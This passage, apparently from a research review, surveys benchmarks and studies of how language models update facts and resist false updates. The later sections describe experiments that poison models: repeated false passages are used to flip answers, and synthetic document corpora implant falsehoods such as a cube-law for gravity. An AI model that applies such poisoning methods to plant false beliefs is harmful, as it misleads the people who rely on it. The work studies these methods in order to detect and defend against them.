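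EvolvingQA (2024) again used monthly Wikipedia edits, with questions written by GPT-3.5. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that EvolvingQA contains 23,283 edited facts, 49,504 unchanged ones and 198,109 new ones. EvolvingQA's main improvement was to score the outdated answer separately, which distinguishes a model that still gives the old value from one that is guessing. Later benchmarks such as TiC-LM and WikiBigEdit use dated snapshots on a much larger scale.

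### Invented news and amended laws

Snapshot tests become outdated because newer models have already been trained on the changes. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the changes for their benchmark, KUP. GPT-4o proposed a plausible change for each of 1,000 people, companies, landmarks and other subjects, and wrote five news articles about each change. Li and Goyal kept only the cases in which the tested models accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the invented articles mixed with real news about the same subjects.

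Ordinary continual pretraining had little effect. When a multiple-choice question offered both the old and the new statement, Llama chose the new one 5.7 percent of the time and the old one 83.6 percent. Asking Llama to recall related information before answering raised its choice of the new statement to 17.3 percent. Li and Goyal's method also puts some of the model's earlier recollections of the subject before each training article. Llama then chose the new statement 45.1 percent of the time, about as often as the old one.

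A harder set of 60 questions tested whether the models would use an update without being reminded of it. For example, a model that has learned that H&M has left Russia may still recommend its shops in Moscow. The trained models' answers reflected the new fact in at most 3 percent of cases and the old one in 78 to 85 percent. Even when given the right articles, models relied on the old fact about a quarter of the time. Li and Goyal note that larger models may behave differently.

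They also found that training loss was a poor indicator of whether the models would answer correctly. The articles behind correctly answered questions were no easier for the models to predict than those behind wrongly answered ones. A developer therefore can't conclude from a falling loss that a model has updated its answers.

evolveQA (2025) uses real changes, taken from the update records of two cloud-computing services and the World Health Organization. Its results suggest that stale answers come partly from a failure to use stored knowledge. On its 922 questions, as Phan and Nguyen note, models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves.

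In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested models on official documents that change through amendments. Their benchmark, TIDE, published that August, has 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. An amendment to a customs rule names the rule it replaces and the date it takes effect, so these documents contain explicit evidence of genuine change, which most web text lacks. The best of nine recent models averaged 68.5 percent. Accuracy reached 59.7 percent when the model had to work out the relevant date for itself, and 26.7 percent when a misleading introduction gave the wrong version of the rule.

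That last result comes from only 116 questions, but it suggests that models find a correct version more easily than they reject a wrong one. TIDE also has 498 statements, in some of which the researchers altered a value, a date or a document name. These could have tested whether models accept false statements and whether they reject true ones, but Sobhani and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for altered and unaltered statements together, which doesn't show which error a model makes more often.

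*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (September 2026) presents ParallelEvents, a benchmark of simulated elections, disasters and tournaments set between 2030 and 2035. It has 41 networks of connected facts, and its makers edited about 35 percent of the people, places and other entities by hand to keep the story consistent. They criticise snapshot tests for going out of date, since a question about the change from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak no longer tests anything in a model trained after it.

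They also criticise tests that edit well-established facts, because a false edit clashes with other facts the model knows. If an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, a question about which countries might win the European football championship no longer has a clear answer. To measure the problem, they checked whether the subject and original answer of each edited fact appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. This was true of 38.43 percent of the pairs in MQuAKE-CF and 10.16 percent in CounterFact, two popular editing tests, but only 0.39 percent in ParallelEvents. After fine-tuning on edits to these heavily documented pairs, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86 percent of related questions correctly.

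This is a good argument for ParallelEvents as a test of learning, but the clash is useful evidence for detecting misinformation. A model should treat the claim that the United Kingdom is in Oceania as suspect because it contradicts so much else, and a benchmark built to avoid such contradictions removes that evidence.

ParallelEvents also penalises some reasonable caution. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 72.53 percent of the time under methods that supplied the relevant facts when asking the question. Whatever the reason, a model in 2026 has good grounds to doubt a report of who won the 2034 World Cup. The training method proposed with the benchmark improves accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods, partly by rewarding the new answer over the old one and over declining to answer. It also rewards declining to answer questions about something unknown, but it has no training examples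 in which the old answer is right and the new one is false.

### The same behaviour as success and as failure

Editing tests go further and reward models for accepting falsehoods. CounterFact, which researchers use to evaluate methods such as ROME, consists of false statements for a method to write into a model. The main measure is efficacy, which *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines as the share of edited questions to which the model now gives the new answer:

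$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(y^e = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\theta'}(y' \mid x_e)\right)\right]$$

Here $x_e$ is the question, $y^e$ is the requested answer, and $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the edit. Two further measures test whether the new answer carries over to rephrased questions and whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A method that made a model answer "Lyon" to every question about France's capital, and changed nothing else, would score perfectly on all three measures.

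That is reasonable for testing a tool. A developer who orders an edit wants the model to comply, and a false target ensures that the model hadn't already learned the answer. But efficacy doesn't measure whether a model can learn sensibly from new text. In poisoning studies such as *Layer of Truth*, researchers train models on false text to see whether the models learn the falsehoods, so the answer "Lyon" counts as a failure.

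The two kinds of test also tend to use different facts. Li and Goyal examined ConflictBank, a collection of conflicting claims, and found it suitable for studying misinformation but not updating. Two-thirds of its conflicts alter facts that cannot change. Among the rest, over 40 percent of the new claims are logically impossible, such as an award to someone who had already died. KUP, by contrast, contains only plausible changes to changeable facts. A model could therefore do well on both by accepting whatever sounds plausible. Such a model would learn of Mansouri's appointment but would also believe an invented report that someone else had replaced her.

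Tests that put the new text in the prompt have the same scoring conflict. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives models a deliberately false passage and counts it as "stubbornness" when a model keeps its original, correct answer. The test is meant to measure whether models follow the text they are given, but a developer worried about false updates would want keeping the correct answer to count as a success.

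Other tests leave out facts that stay the same. *StaleBench* (2026) starts from the 5,839 facts in TempLAMA, a set of dated Wikidata facts, and tests only 892 that changed between 2010 and 2020. It excludes the unchanging facts because they cannot produce a stale answer, but false updates most clearly threaten those facts.

ViAdminShift covers Vietnam's reform of July 2025, which reduced 63 provinces to 34. Phan and Nguyen use the places that the reform left unchanged as a control group, which can reveal whether a model assumes the reform changed everything. But every passage the models read was true as of its date, so a model never has to reject a false report of a reform.

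### Scoring both errors

A fairer test would mix genuine changes with false updates and report how often the model accepts each. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a standard way to combine the two rates. Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of genuine changes the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ the share of false updates it accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models should act, gives the formulas

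$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of claim, and is zero if it accepts both equally often. The second, $c$, measures its general caution. It is positive for a model that tends to reject claims and negative for one that tends to accept them.

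The numbers in this table are an illustration and do not come from real models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes accepted | 90% | 70% |
| False updates accepted | 60% | 5% |
| Separation ($d'$) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Caution ($c$) | −0.8 | 0.6 |

A snapshot test contains only genuine changes, so it would rank Model A first, whereas a poisoning test would rank Model B first. Measured by $d'$, Model B is much better at telling genuine changes from misinformation.

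A model that separates genuine changes from false updates better can still make more mistakes on a particular batch. With 80 genuine changes and 20 false updates, Model A would make 20 errors (8 stale answers and 12 accepted falsehoods) and Model B would make 25 (24 and 1). Model B rejects too many updates for a batch in which most are true. If a developer could relax Model B's threshold until it also accepted 90 percent of genuine changes, it would accept only about 19 percent of false updates, and its total would fall to about 12 errors. This calculation assumes that the evidence for both kinds of claim follows normal curves of equal width, which a real test would have to check by measuring the model at several thresholds. A benchmark should therefore report both rates as well as $d'$, so that developers can weigh the errors by how much harm they do.

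### A benchmark with matched passages

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) does measure both sides on the same questions. It uses 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage and a false passage of similar length and style. A third passage left the question unanswered. The benchmark measures how often a model answers correctly after reading the true passage, and how often it gives the planted answer after reading the false one. The table shows three of the models tested, instructed to use both the passage and their own knowledge. The $d'$ values are calculated from the two rates.

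| Model | Events | Right answer, true passage | Planted answer, false passage | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Before cutoff | 92.3% | 42.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | After cutoff | 86.9% | 92.0% | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | Before cutoff | 85.8% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | After cutoff | 86.2% | 80.5% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Before cutoff | 77.4% | 79.9% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | After cutoff | 82.7% | 93.4% | −0.6 |

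For events before their training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini could often use information learned in training to reject a false passage. For later events, none of the models usefully distinguished true passages from false ones. The slightly negative values do not necessarily mean that models are biased toward falsehoods, since the true passages may have been harder to answer from.

FutureBench also shows that a model can seem to improve on a test with only false passages without getting better at telling true passages from false ones. Lai and Huang told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then either answer from it or decline. With this instruction, the share of planted answers it adopted about events after its cutoff fell from 71.6 to 60.9 percent. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6 to 56.0 percent, because it declined to answer more often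 in general. Its $d'$ went from zero to about −0.1.

The models are not to blame for all of this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that we should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. FutureBench's passages name no sources, and the model has little relevant memory to compare them with when the event is recent. A human expert who had missed the news would do no better. Matching true and false passages this closely removes the clues that distinguish real reports from fake ones, such as who published them and whether anyone else confirmed them.

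FutureBench also used Gemini both to write the passages and to grade the answers. Another model checked samples of the grades, but no human did. The most important limit is that the questions are about particular events, such as whom Joe Biden chose as health secretary in December 2020. A true passage about a recent event usually adds a fact without replacing an old one, so the benchmark compares true information with false information more than it compares real changes with false updates.

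WikiRecentChanges (2026) is closer in that respect. It has about 2,400 recently changed facts and about as many stable ones, each with a statement that conflicts with what the model believes. According to the summary in *BlindToChange* (2026), models' reasoning raised the possibility of change for the changed facts and almost never for the stable ones, but this rarely affected their final answers. If so, models may have some of the information they need but fail to use it. However, because the changed and stable facts are different facts, a model could score well just by treating some kinds of fact as more likely to change.

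A false-alarm rate measured on one set of falsehoods may not hold for another. *Beyond Belief* (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility of 466 genuine news items and 490 false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The genuine items scored 2.1 to 2.4 points higher on average. For the two models also tested on newly generated misinformation, the gap was 1.5 to 1.8 points smaller on the new material. The two collections differ in format and source, so this doesn't prove that generated falsehoods are more convincing.

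FutureBench and WikiRecentChanges both put the new text in the prompt, whereas KUP, TemporalWiki and the other training benchmarks contain no matching set of false updates. A two-sided training test could pair real appointments with invented ones for similar offices, and train a model on reports of both. The reports would need realistic differences in source and confirmation, or the model would have no basis for telling real appointments from invented ones. Invented events could replace the genuine changes, as they do in KUP, only if researchers also built a fictional world with reliable and unreliable sources. Real appointments would not require a fictional world, but they would have to postdate the model's cutoff, so researchers would need to replace them for each new generation of models.

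## Whether models know which facts can change and what becomes of old answers

To apply the Bayesian calculation, a language model would need to have learned roughly how often each kind of fact changes. Models have learned some of this, but there is little evidence that they use it to judge new claims. They can also keep treating the old value as true after an update.

### Information about change inside the model

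In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) looked for information about which facts can change in six models of about 7 billion weights each. They divided 35 Wikidata relations into three groups. Thirteen relations change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. Twelve are fixed and have a single right answer, such as where someone was born. Ten are fixed but have several right answers at once, such as which countries border France. The last group is a control, because text that names several clubs for one player looks much like text that names several neighbours for one country. A model that only picked up on multiple answers would treat the first and last groups alike.

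The models were less accurate and less confident about changeable facts than fixed ones. Fierro and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token. Llama 2's confidence averaged 0.55 on fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 on fixed facts with several, and 0.28 on changeable facts. The lower confidence is weak evidence that the model represents change, because its answers about changeable facts were also much less accurate, scoring 26.6 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, compared with 59.1 for fixed facts with one answer.

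Better evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. Fierro and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer to separate changeable facts from fixed ones, then tested it on relations it had not seen. It was generally 85 to 89 percent accurate when the fixed facts had one answer, and 74 to 88 percent when they had several. A classifier that saw only the sentences' wording reached 64 and 60 percent, respectively.

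A probe can sometimes succeed by memorising arbitrary labels, so Fierro and colleagues also gave each relation a random label and compared how hard the two sets of labels were to learn, measured by the number of bits needed to transmit them with the probe's help. For Llama 2, the real labels took 537 bits and the random ones 4,722. The subjects' prominence didn't explain the result either. Among subjects of similar prominence, the probes were right about 85 to 95 percent of the time, while guessing from prominence would have been right 46 percent of the time.

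### Predicting how long a fact will last

The Bayesian calculation needs more than a yes-or-no label, because capitals and prime ministers can both change, but at very different rates. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained models to predict how long a fact will stay true. For example, the statement that Athens held the last Summer Olympics stays true for four years.

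Researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how long facts stay true, using durations from Wikidata and from news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". On questions people had typed into a search engine, it predicted 65 percent of durations to within three years, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average. The mean error was still about eight years, probably because a few long-lived facts produced very large errors.

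Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to reduce a question-answering system's confidence in its old answers:

$$c_m = c(q,a)\sum_{d \ge m} P(d \mid q,a)$$

$c(q,a)$ is the system's original confidence in answer $a$ to question $q$, $m$ is the time since its training, and $P(d \mid q,a)$ is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for a duration $d$. Suppose a system is 80 percent confident about who runs a company, and the predictor gives a 40 percent chance that such an appointment lasts at least three years. Three years after training, the system's confidence falls to 32 percent. The sum plays the same role as $e^{-rt}$ in the Bayesian calculation but does not assume a constant rate.

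The method measures time from the end of training and ignores when the fact began. This makes no difference if the rate of change is constant, because a leader who has served three years is then no more likely to leave than a new one. It matters a great deal for fixed terms. If a president was three years into a four-year term when training ended, a predicted duration of four years leaves the system confident for three years too long.

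Zhang and Choi tested two systems trained on 2018 answers against the correct answers for 2021, which differed for 157 of the 322 questions. One of them, T5, answers from stored knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 36.0 to 17.4 percent. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.265. Adjusting its confidence based on how long each answer was predicted to stay correct cut the error to 0.131, close to the 0.116 possible with perfect knowledge of which answers had changed.

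Most of this gain came from lowering confidence in all answers. When Zhang and Choi cut each answer's confidence by the same amount, T5's calibration error fell to 0.180, a drop equal to 63 percent of the full improvement. The same method produced 88 percent of the improvement for the second system, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia. T5's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, stayed at 0.77, so the adjusted confidence was no better at picking out the right answers.

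The predictions were more useful for deciding when to look something up. A combined system searched a newer copy of Wikipedia when the predicted chance that a fact had changed was at least 50 percent, and otherwise answered from stored knowledge. It searched for 46 percent of the questions and answered 20.5 percent of all questions correctly, slightly more than the 19.6 percent from always searching.

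Large models at the time were bad at telling questions whose answers had changed from those whose answers had not. GPT-4 declined to answer 95 percent of the changed questions but also 79 percent of the unchanged ones, a sensitivity ($d'$) of only about 0.8.

An update also requires more than lowering confidence in an old answer. After several years, a model has good reason to doubt that Akhannouch is still prime minister, but that doubt is no reason to believe whichever name a new article gives.

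### Asking models which questions can change

Pletenev and colleagues built the EverGreenQA test set in 2025 to check whether newer models can recognise changeable facts when asked directly. It has 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of a chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen or mutable. In most fields, they counted a fact as evergreen if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, and they used common sense in unclear cases. For instance, nobody expects to discover a new largest lake, but the largest known star changed fairly recently.

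Whether a fact counts as evergreen depends on how stable its accepted answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong. The human chromosome count of 48 and Malabo's status as the capital of Equatorial Guinea would both have counted as evergreen shortly before the accepted answers changed.

Models did fairly well at this task. Pletenev and colleagues scored them on a scale where perfect labelling gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.637. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, while a small classifier trained on the dataset scored 0.906. A classifier based on MuLan's data scored only 0.340, which is so far below chance that it suggests the two datasets use different criteria for which facts can change. Pletenev and colleagues point out that MuLan assigns one label to each relation and labels some changeable relations, such as a town's sister cities, as fixed.

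The trained classifier had the most trouble with superlatives. It classified the biggest star in the sky as a permanent fact, but the length of the shortest war in history as one that might change. It also lacked information it needed. For example, the number of books by an author is fixed only if the author is dead, which the classifier could not reliably determine.

A model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer can change. Across 11 models, the correlation between two common measures of uncertainty and the evergreen label, which marks whether an answer stays the same over time, was between 0.17 and 0.35. Models can be unsure for many other reasons, such as never having learned the answer, so developers should not treat low confidence as a measure of how often an answer changes.

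At least one deployed system behaved as if it took changeability into account. Pletenev and colleagues gave GPT-4o 400 questions and recorded when it chose to search the web. Its choices correlated at 0.66 or higher with both the human labels and the classifier's predictions, and at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. GPT-4o may have recognised changeable questions itself, or OpenAI may have given it a search policy that picked them out. The results show when the system looked for newer text, but not how it evaluated what it found.

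### Which facts give way to a contradicting document

Ideally, a model's answers would be fairly easy to override for changeable facts and hard to override for fixed ones. Fierro and colleagues found a tendency in this direction in five of six models. They chose facts that each model had answered correctly and with high confidence, then gave the model a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated a randomly chosen replacement answer. Llama 2 gave the replacement for 73 percent of changeable facts and 57 percent of fixed facts with one answer. The exception was the original LLaMA, which gave it for 59 percent of the changeable facts and 72 percent of the fixed ones.

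*DynamicQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 all changed their answers to match a passage most often when the question was about a static fact. The dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about temporal facts and 694 about disputable facts, whose answers depend on one's viewpoint. It pairs the static and temporal questions with Wikipedia passages, both in the original wording and with the answer replaced by a similar one. The disputable questions come from Wikipedia edits that other editors reversed, with a passage for each side. Llama 2 changed its answer to match the passage in 78 percent of static cases, 61 percent of temporal cases and 64 percent of disputable cases.

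DynamicQA is a poor test of whether a document can override a fact a model has learned. Without a passage, Llama 2 answered only 23 percent of the static questions and 18 percent of the temporal ones correctly, so most passages did not contradict a correct answer. The persuasion rates also combine original and altered passages, so they don't separate learning a true answer from accepting a false one. If passages did generally change answers about static facts most easily, that would be a problem for updating, because those answers should be the hardest to change.

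Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) report the 23 and 18 percent figures in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. They corrected an error in DynamicQA's scoring code, then investigated why the two studies disagreed. They reproduced both results and applied each study's method to the other's data. The table shows the results for the chat version of Llama 2. In each cell, the first figure is for fixed facts with one answer and the second is for changeable facts.

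| Data | Persuaded by a passage | Gave the "Imagine that" answer |
|---|---|---|
| MuLan | 70% / 80% | 39% / 52% |
| DynamicQA | 73% / 58% | 44% / 27% |

Whichever method is used, this model's answers about changeable facts are easier to change than its answers about stable facts in MuLan's data, but harder to change in DynamicQA's. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, although the base version of Llama 2 showed almost no difference on DynamicQA's data.

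The most likely explanation is that many of DynamicQA's temporal facts never changed. Marjanović and colleagues identified temporal facts by counting edits in Wikidata, and Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 facts had only two edits. An editor may have fixed a mistake or entered another form of the same name. DynamicQA also uses the same relations for both groups, including who directed a film, which doesn't normally change once the film is out. In the snapshot benchmarks, too, an edit may not reflect a real change.

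MuLan's result is more believable, but it isn't robust either. Dey and colleagues repeated its test on three sizes of Gemma 3, and changeable facts were clearly easier to replace only in the model with 4 billion weights. In the models with 1 billion and 12 billion, the difference was less than one percentage point. They conclude that the question remains open. Augenstein's *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) repeats DynamicQA's conclusion that retrieved documents are less likely to update facts that change regularly, but that conclusion is too general given the problems with the labels.

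Even settling this question would not show that models can recognise a false update. The replacements in MuLan were random, and a model can follow a prompt that begins "Imagine that" without treating the replacement as true. As with WikiRecentChanges, a model could also look sensible on this test just by treating some kinds of fact as easier to change.

### The old answer after an update

When training changes a model's answer, the model may still recognize the old one even if it no longer produces it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences, then tested whether each model could produce an answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") and verify one ("Is this the cure?"). The models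 learned to verify answers before they could produce them, and further training on unrelated facts damaged verification less than production.

Next, Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every sentence and continued training. The models began to produce the new answer and almost entirely stopped producing the old one. But when asked to verify each answer, they confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because nothing in the new sentences indicates that the old answer is wrong.

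They argue that real updates have the same gap, because new text rarely states that an old value is obsolete. This seems less true of public offices, where reports of an appointment usually name the predecessor. Some of the invented facts also allow two answers. A disease can have more than one cure, so a model that confirms both isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

The old answer may also have been unusually easy to replace, because the models had learned it recently and from only ten sentences. In Li and Goyal's KUP benchmark, the old facts came from a model's original training, and ordinary continual pretraining rarely replaced them. Facts that have been written about for years are probably harder to replace, even in the model's output.

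A model should go on confirming the old answer for past dates if the new value reflects a real change, but not if it corrects an error. The invented sentences gave no dates and no reason for the change, so the models could not have learned which response was right. If the new value was a false update, the surviving old answer might be useful, because a model that produces one answer but confirms another may have had a true fact overwritten. Nobody has tested this mismatch as a warning sign. A developer who checks an update only by asking the model to produce answers would miss the old answers it still confirms.

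Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. The models wrongly said yes more often for songs that had held that rank in a nearby week than for other songs from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs that had held the rank one week away and had faded by five weeks.

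This may be due more to imprecise dates than to old answers surviving an update. If old answers were surviving, models should mostly confuse a week with earlier ones. GPT-5.4 did lean towards earlier weeks, but Gemini 3 Flash confused a week with earlier and later ones about equally often. Unlike offices, chart positions are also tied to a particular week, and each chart remains true of its own week, so nothing in the data makes an old value wrong.

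### Newer answers that a model has learned but does not give

A model may also have learned both values and still give the stale one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. Let $q$ be a question such as "Who is the president of this country?" and $t$ a date when the newer answer was correct. A conflict exists if

$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad\text{but}\quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, t) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, t)$$

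The model favours the older name when the question has no date and the newer name when it has one. Hossain and colleagues also excluded cases in which the newer name's probability averaged below about 5 percent per token even with a date, since the model may never have learned that name.

They tested four open models on 8,746 changes of officeholder between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The table gives the share of usable cases that were conflicts, followed by how often two kinds of prompt made the model favour the newer name. The last column is the AUROC of a detector for these conflicts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

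| Model | Conflicts | Fixed by a date | Fixed by asking for the current fact | Detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 0.60 |

Adding a date worked much better than asking for the most up-to-date answer, possibly because these models have linked names to years without reliably identifying the current year. But the definition partly guarantees this result, because Hossain and colleagues selected cases in which a date already favoured the newer name. The 61 to 81 percent shows that the effect usually survives a change in how the prompt gives the date, but dates may not fix most stale answers.

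Conflicts of this kind account for only a small part of the models' preference for older names. Each model favoured the older of the two names in 53 to 54 percent of all cases. The conflicts in the table make up about 2 percent of those cases for the smallest model and 13 percent for Llama. In the rest, the model either gave the newer name too little probability or didn't clearly prefer it even with a date. The benchmark also includes successive changes in the same post, so the "newer" name may also have been out of date.

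Hossain and colleagues note that their rates don't estimate how often users would encounter the problem. The tests compare the probabilities of two given names, whereas a user sees whatever the model writes. When the models wrote freely, neither dates nor any other method consistently produced the newer name.

The detector was a linear probe that read the model's activations on the undated question. It caught 3 to 23 percent of the conflicts at the threshold Hossain and colleagues chose. Instead of using a detector, a developer could add the date to every question, which changed only 2 to 7 percent of answers in a control group without conflicts. However, a date in the question can only bring out what the model has already learned. If the model had learned a false update from text dated this year, adding today's date might bring that out too.

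### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. MuLan's probe could usually tell a changeable fact from a fixed one, but the difference might not affect how the model responds to a claim that France has a new capital. A failed probe is also inconclusive. The information that Hossain and colleagues' detector needed may exist in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

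Changing a model's activations and observing its answer gives stronger evidence. Hossain and colleagues copied activations from a dated question into the same question without a date. Copying at a single layer switched the preferred name in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. Adding a fixed vector that represents the average effect of a date switched 29 to 62 percent, compared with 18 to 31 percent for a random vector of the same length, so the vector's direction affects which name the model prefers. It is less clear where the preference arises, because on held-out cases the vector worked at least as well in early layers, where copying had almost no effect.

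These experiments concern a choice between two names that the model has already learned. To test new claims, researchers could use MuLan's probe to push a model's activations towards "changeable" while it reads that the capital of France is now Lyon, and measure whether it accepts the claim more often. If it didn't, the model would probably not be using the information that the probe found. WikiRecentChanges gives some reason to expect no effect, since its models raised the possibility of change in their reasoning but rarely altered their answers. Even a positive result would not show that the same happens when a model learns a claim in continual pretraining.

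## Experiments that train models on false facts

Researchers have trained language models on deliberately false text to measure how easily it replaces what the models have already learned. With enough repetition, a model will give the wrong capital of France. The repetition needed seems to depend on how many other texts give the right answer and on the probability the model assigned to the false claim beforehand. None of these experiments trained models on comparable genuine changes, so they show how often models learn falsehoods but not whether models learn true news any more readily.

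### Repeating falsehoods about familiar facts

For *Layer of Truth*, researchers at the National University of Singapore continued training four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They paired well-established facts with plausible false alternatives, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 1922 for the end of the First World War. They presented both answers in passages styled as encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic writing, and varied the share of passages that gave the false answer. They prepared 212 facts but trained on only 52 because of limited computing power.

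They measured a model's preference as the difference in log-likelihood between the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the true answer and $y^-$ the false one. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Marseille" 0.001, the difference between their natural log probabilities is 6.8. It falls below zero once "Marseille" becomes the more probable answer. The researchers also had the models write answers freely and classified each as true, false or neither.

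When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false. When 90 percent or more were false, it exceeded 55 percent for every model and peaked at about 64 percent for the largest. The abstract gives over 55 percent for false shares of 50 percent and up, which is less precise than the detailed results. The share of answers that were neither true nor false stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout, so the false passages mostly turned true answers into false ones rather than just making the models less sure.

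A model's preference would stay level for a long stretch of training and then flip quickly. With only false passages, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, or about 77 passages per fact. A developer who tests a model after a small update could therefore find nothing wrong, even though a little more of the same text would change the answer.

The number of false passages can't be the only thing that determines how often a model gives the false answer. By the same arithmetic, a full run with 10 percent false passages contained roughly 90 of them per fact, and the models still rarely gave the false answer, probably because each fact also had about 800 true passages.

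This would help in a real update, because more of the new text usually supports a genuine change than a false one. Almost all new text about Morocco's prime minister names Mansouri, while almost all new text about France's capital still names Paris. With ordinary training, a model would tend to learn the genuine change and not the false one, without any judgement about which is true. The advantage disappears for subjects that few people write about, where a single hoax can supply most of the new text.

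Nobody can infer from these percentages what fraction of a real training collection would have to be false to change an answer. The training text consisted only of passages about these 52 facts, so a false share of 10 percent means 10 percent of the text on those facts, not 10 percent of a web crawl. A real update also covers millions of other subjects and repeats most facts far less often.

The researchers also report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, which is surprising because common facts should be the best established. This doesn't show that models handle changeable facts differently, because the time-specific questions seem to be about fixed dates, such as the end of the First World War. The pattern is also inconsistent. The question of which animal runs fastest is among those that held up best in the researchers' ranking, but it is also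 their main case study of a flip from the right answer (cheetah) to the false one (tiger).

In the model with 3 billion weights, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. Copying activations from a clean model into the altered one restored the right answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases. This is only weak evidence that the old answer survives in the altered model, because activations copied from a late layer may already contain the clean model's answer. The old answer did survive in the experiments of Davidson and colleagues.

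The altered models could also generate justifications for their new answers. The largest model's justification for giving helium atomic number 4 was that helium has four protons (it has two). After further training, the false answers remained, but the justifications became repetitive. Most scores on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, did not change significantly, but scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. A developer who relied on a general truthfulness test would probably have missed the false facts.

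### Testing how deeply a model accepts a falsehood

A model may repeat a false statement without using it in other contexts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models apply implanted falsehoods and defend them when challenged. They chose 24 false facts, grouped into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
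|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is wrong on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training text |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Contradicts nothing in the training text |

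For each false fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one false fact at a time.

One of the false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether a model would apply it by asking for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the model would defend it, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

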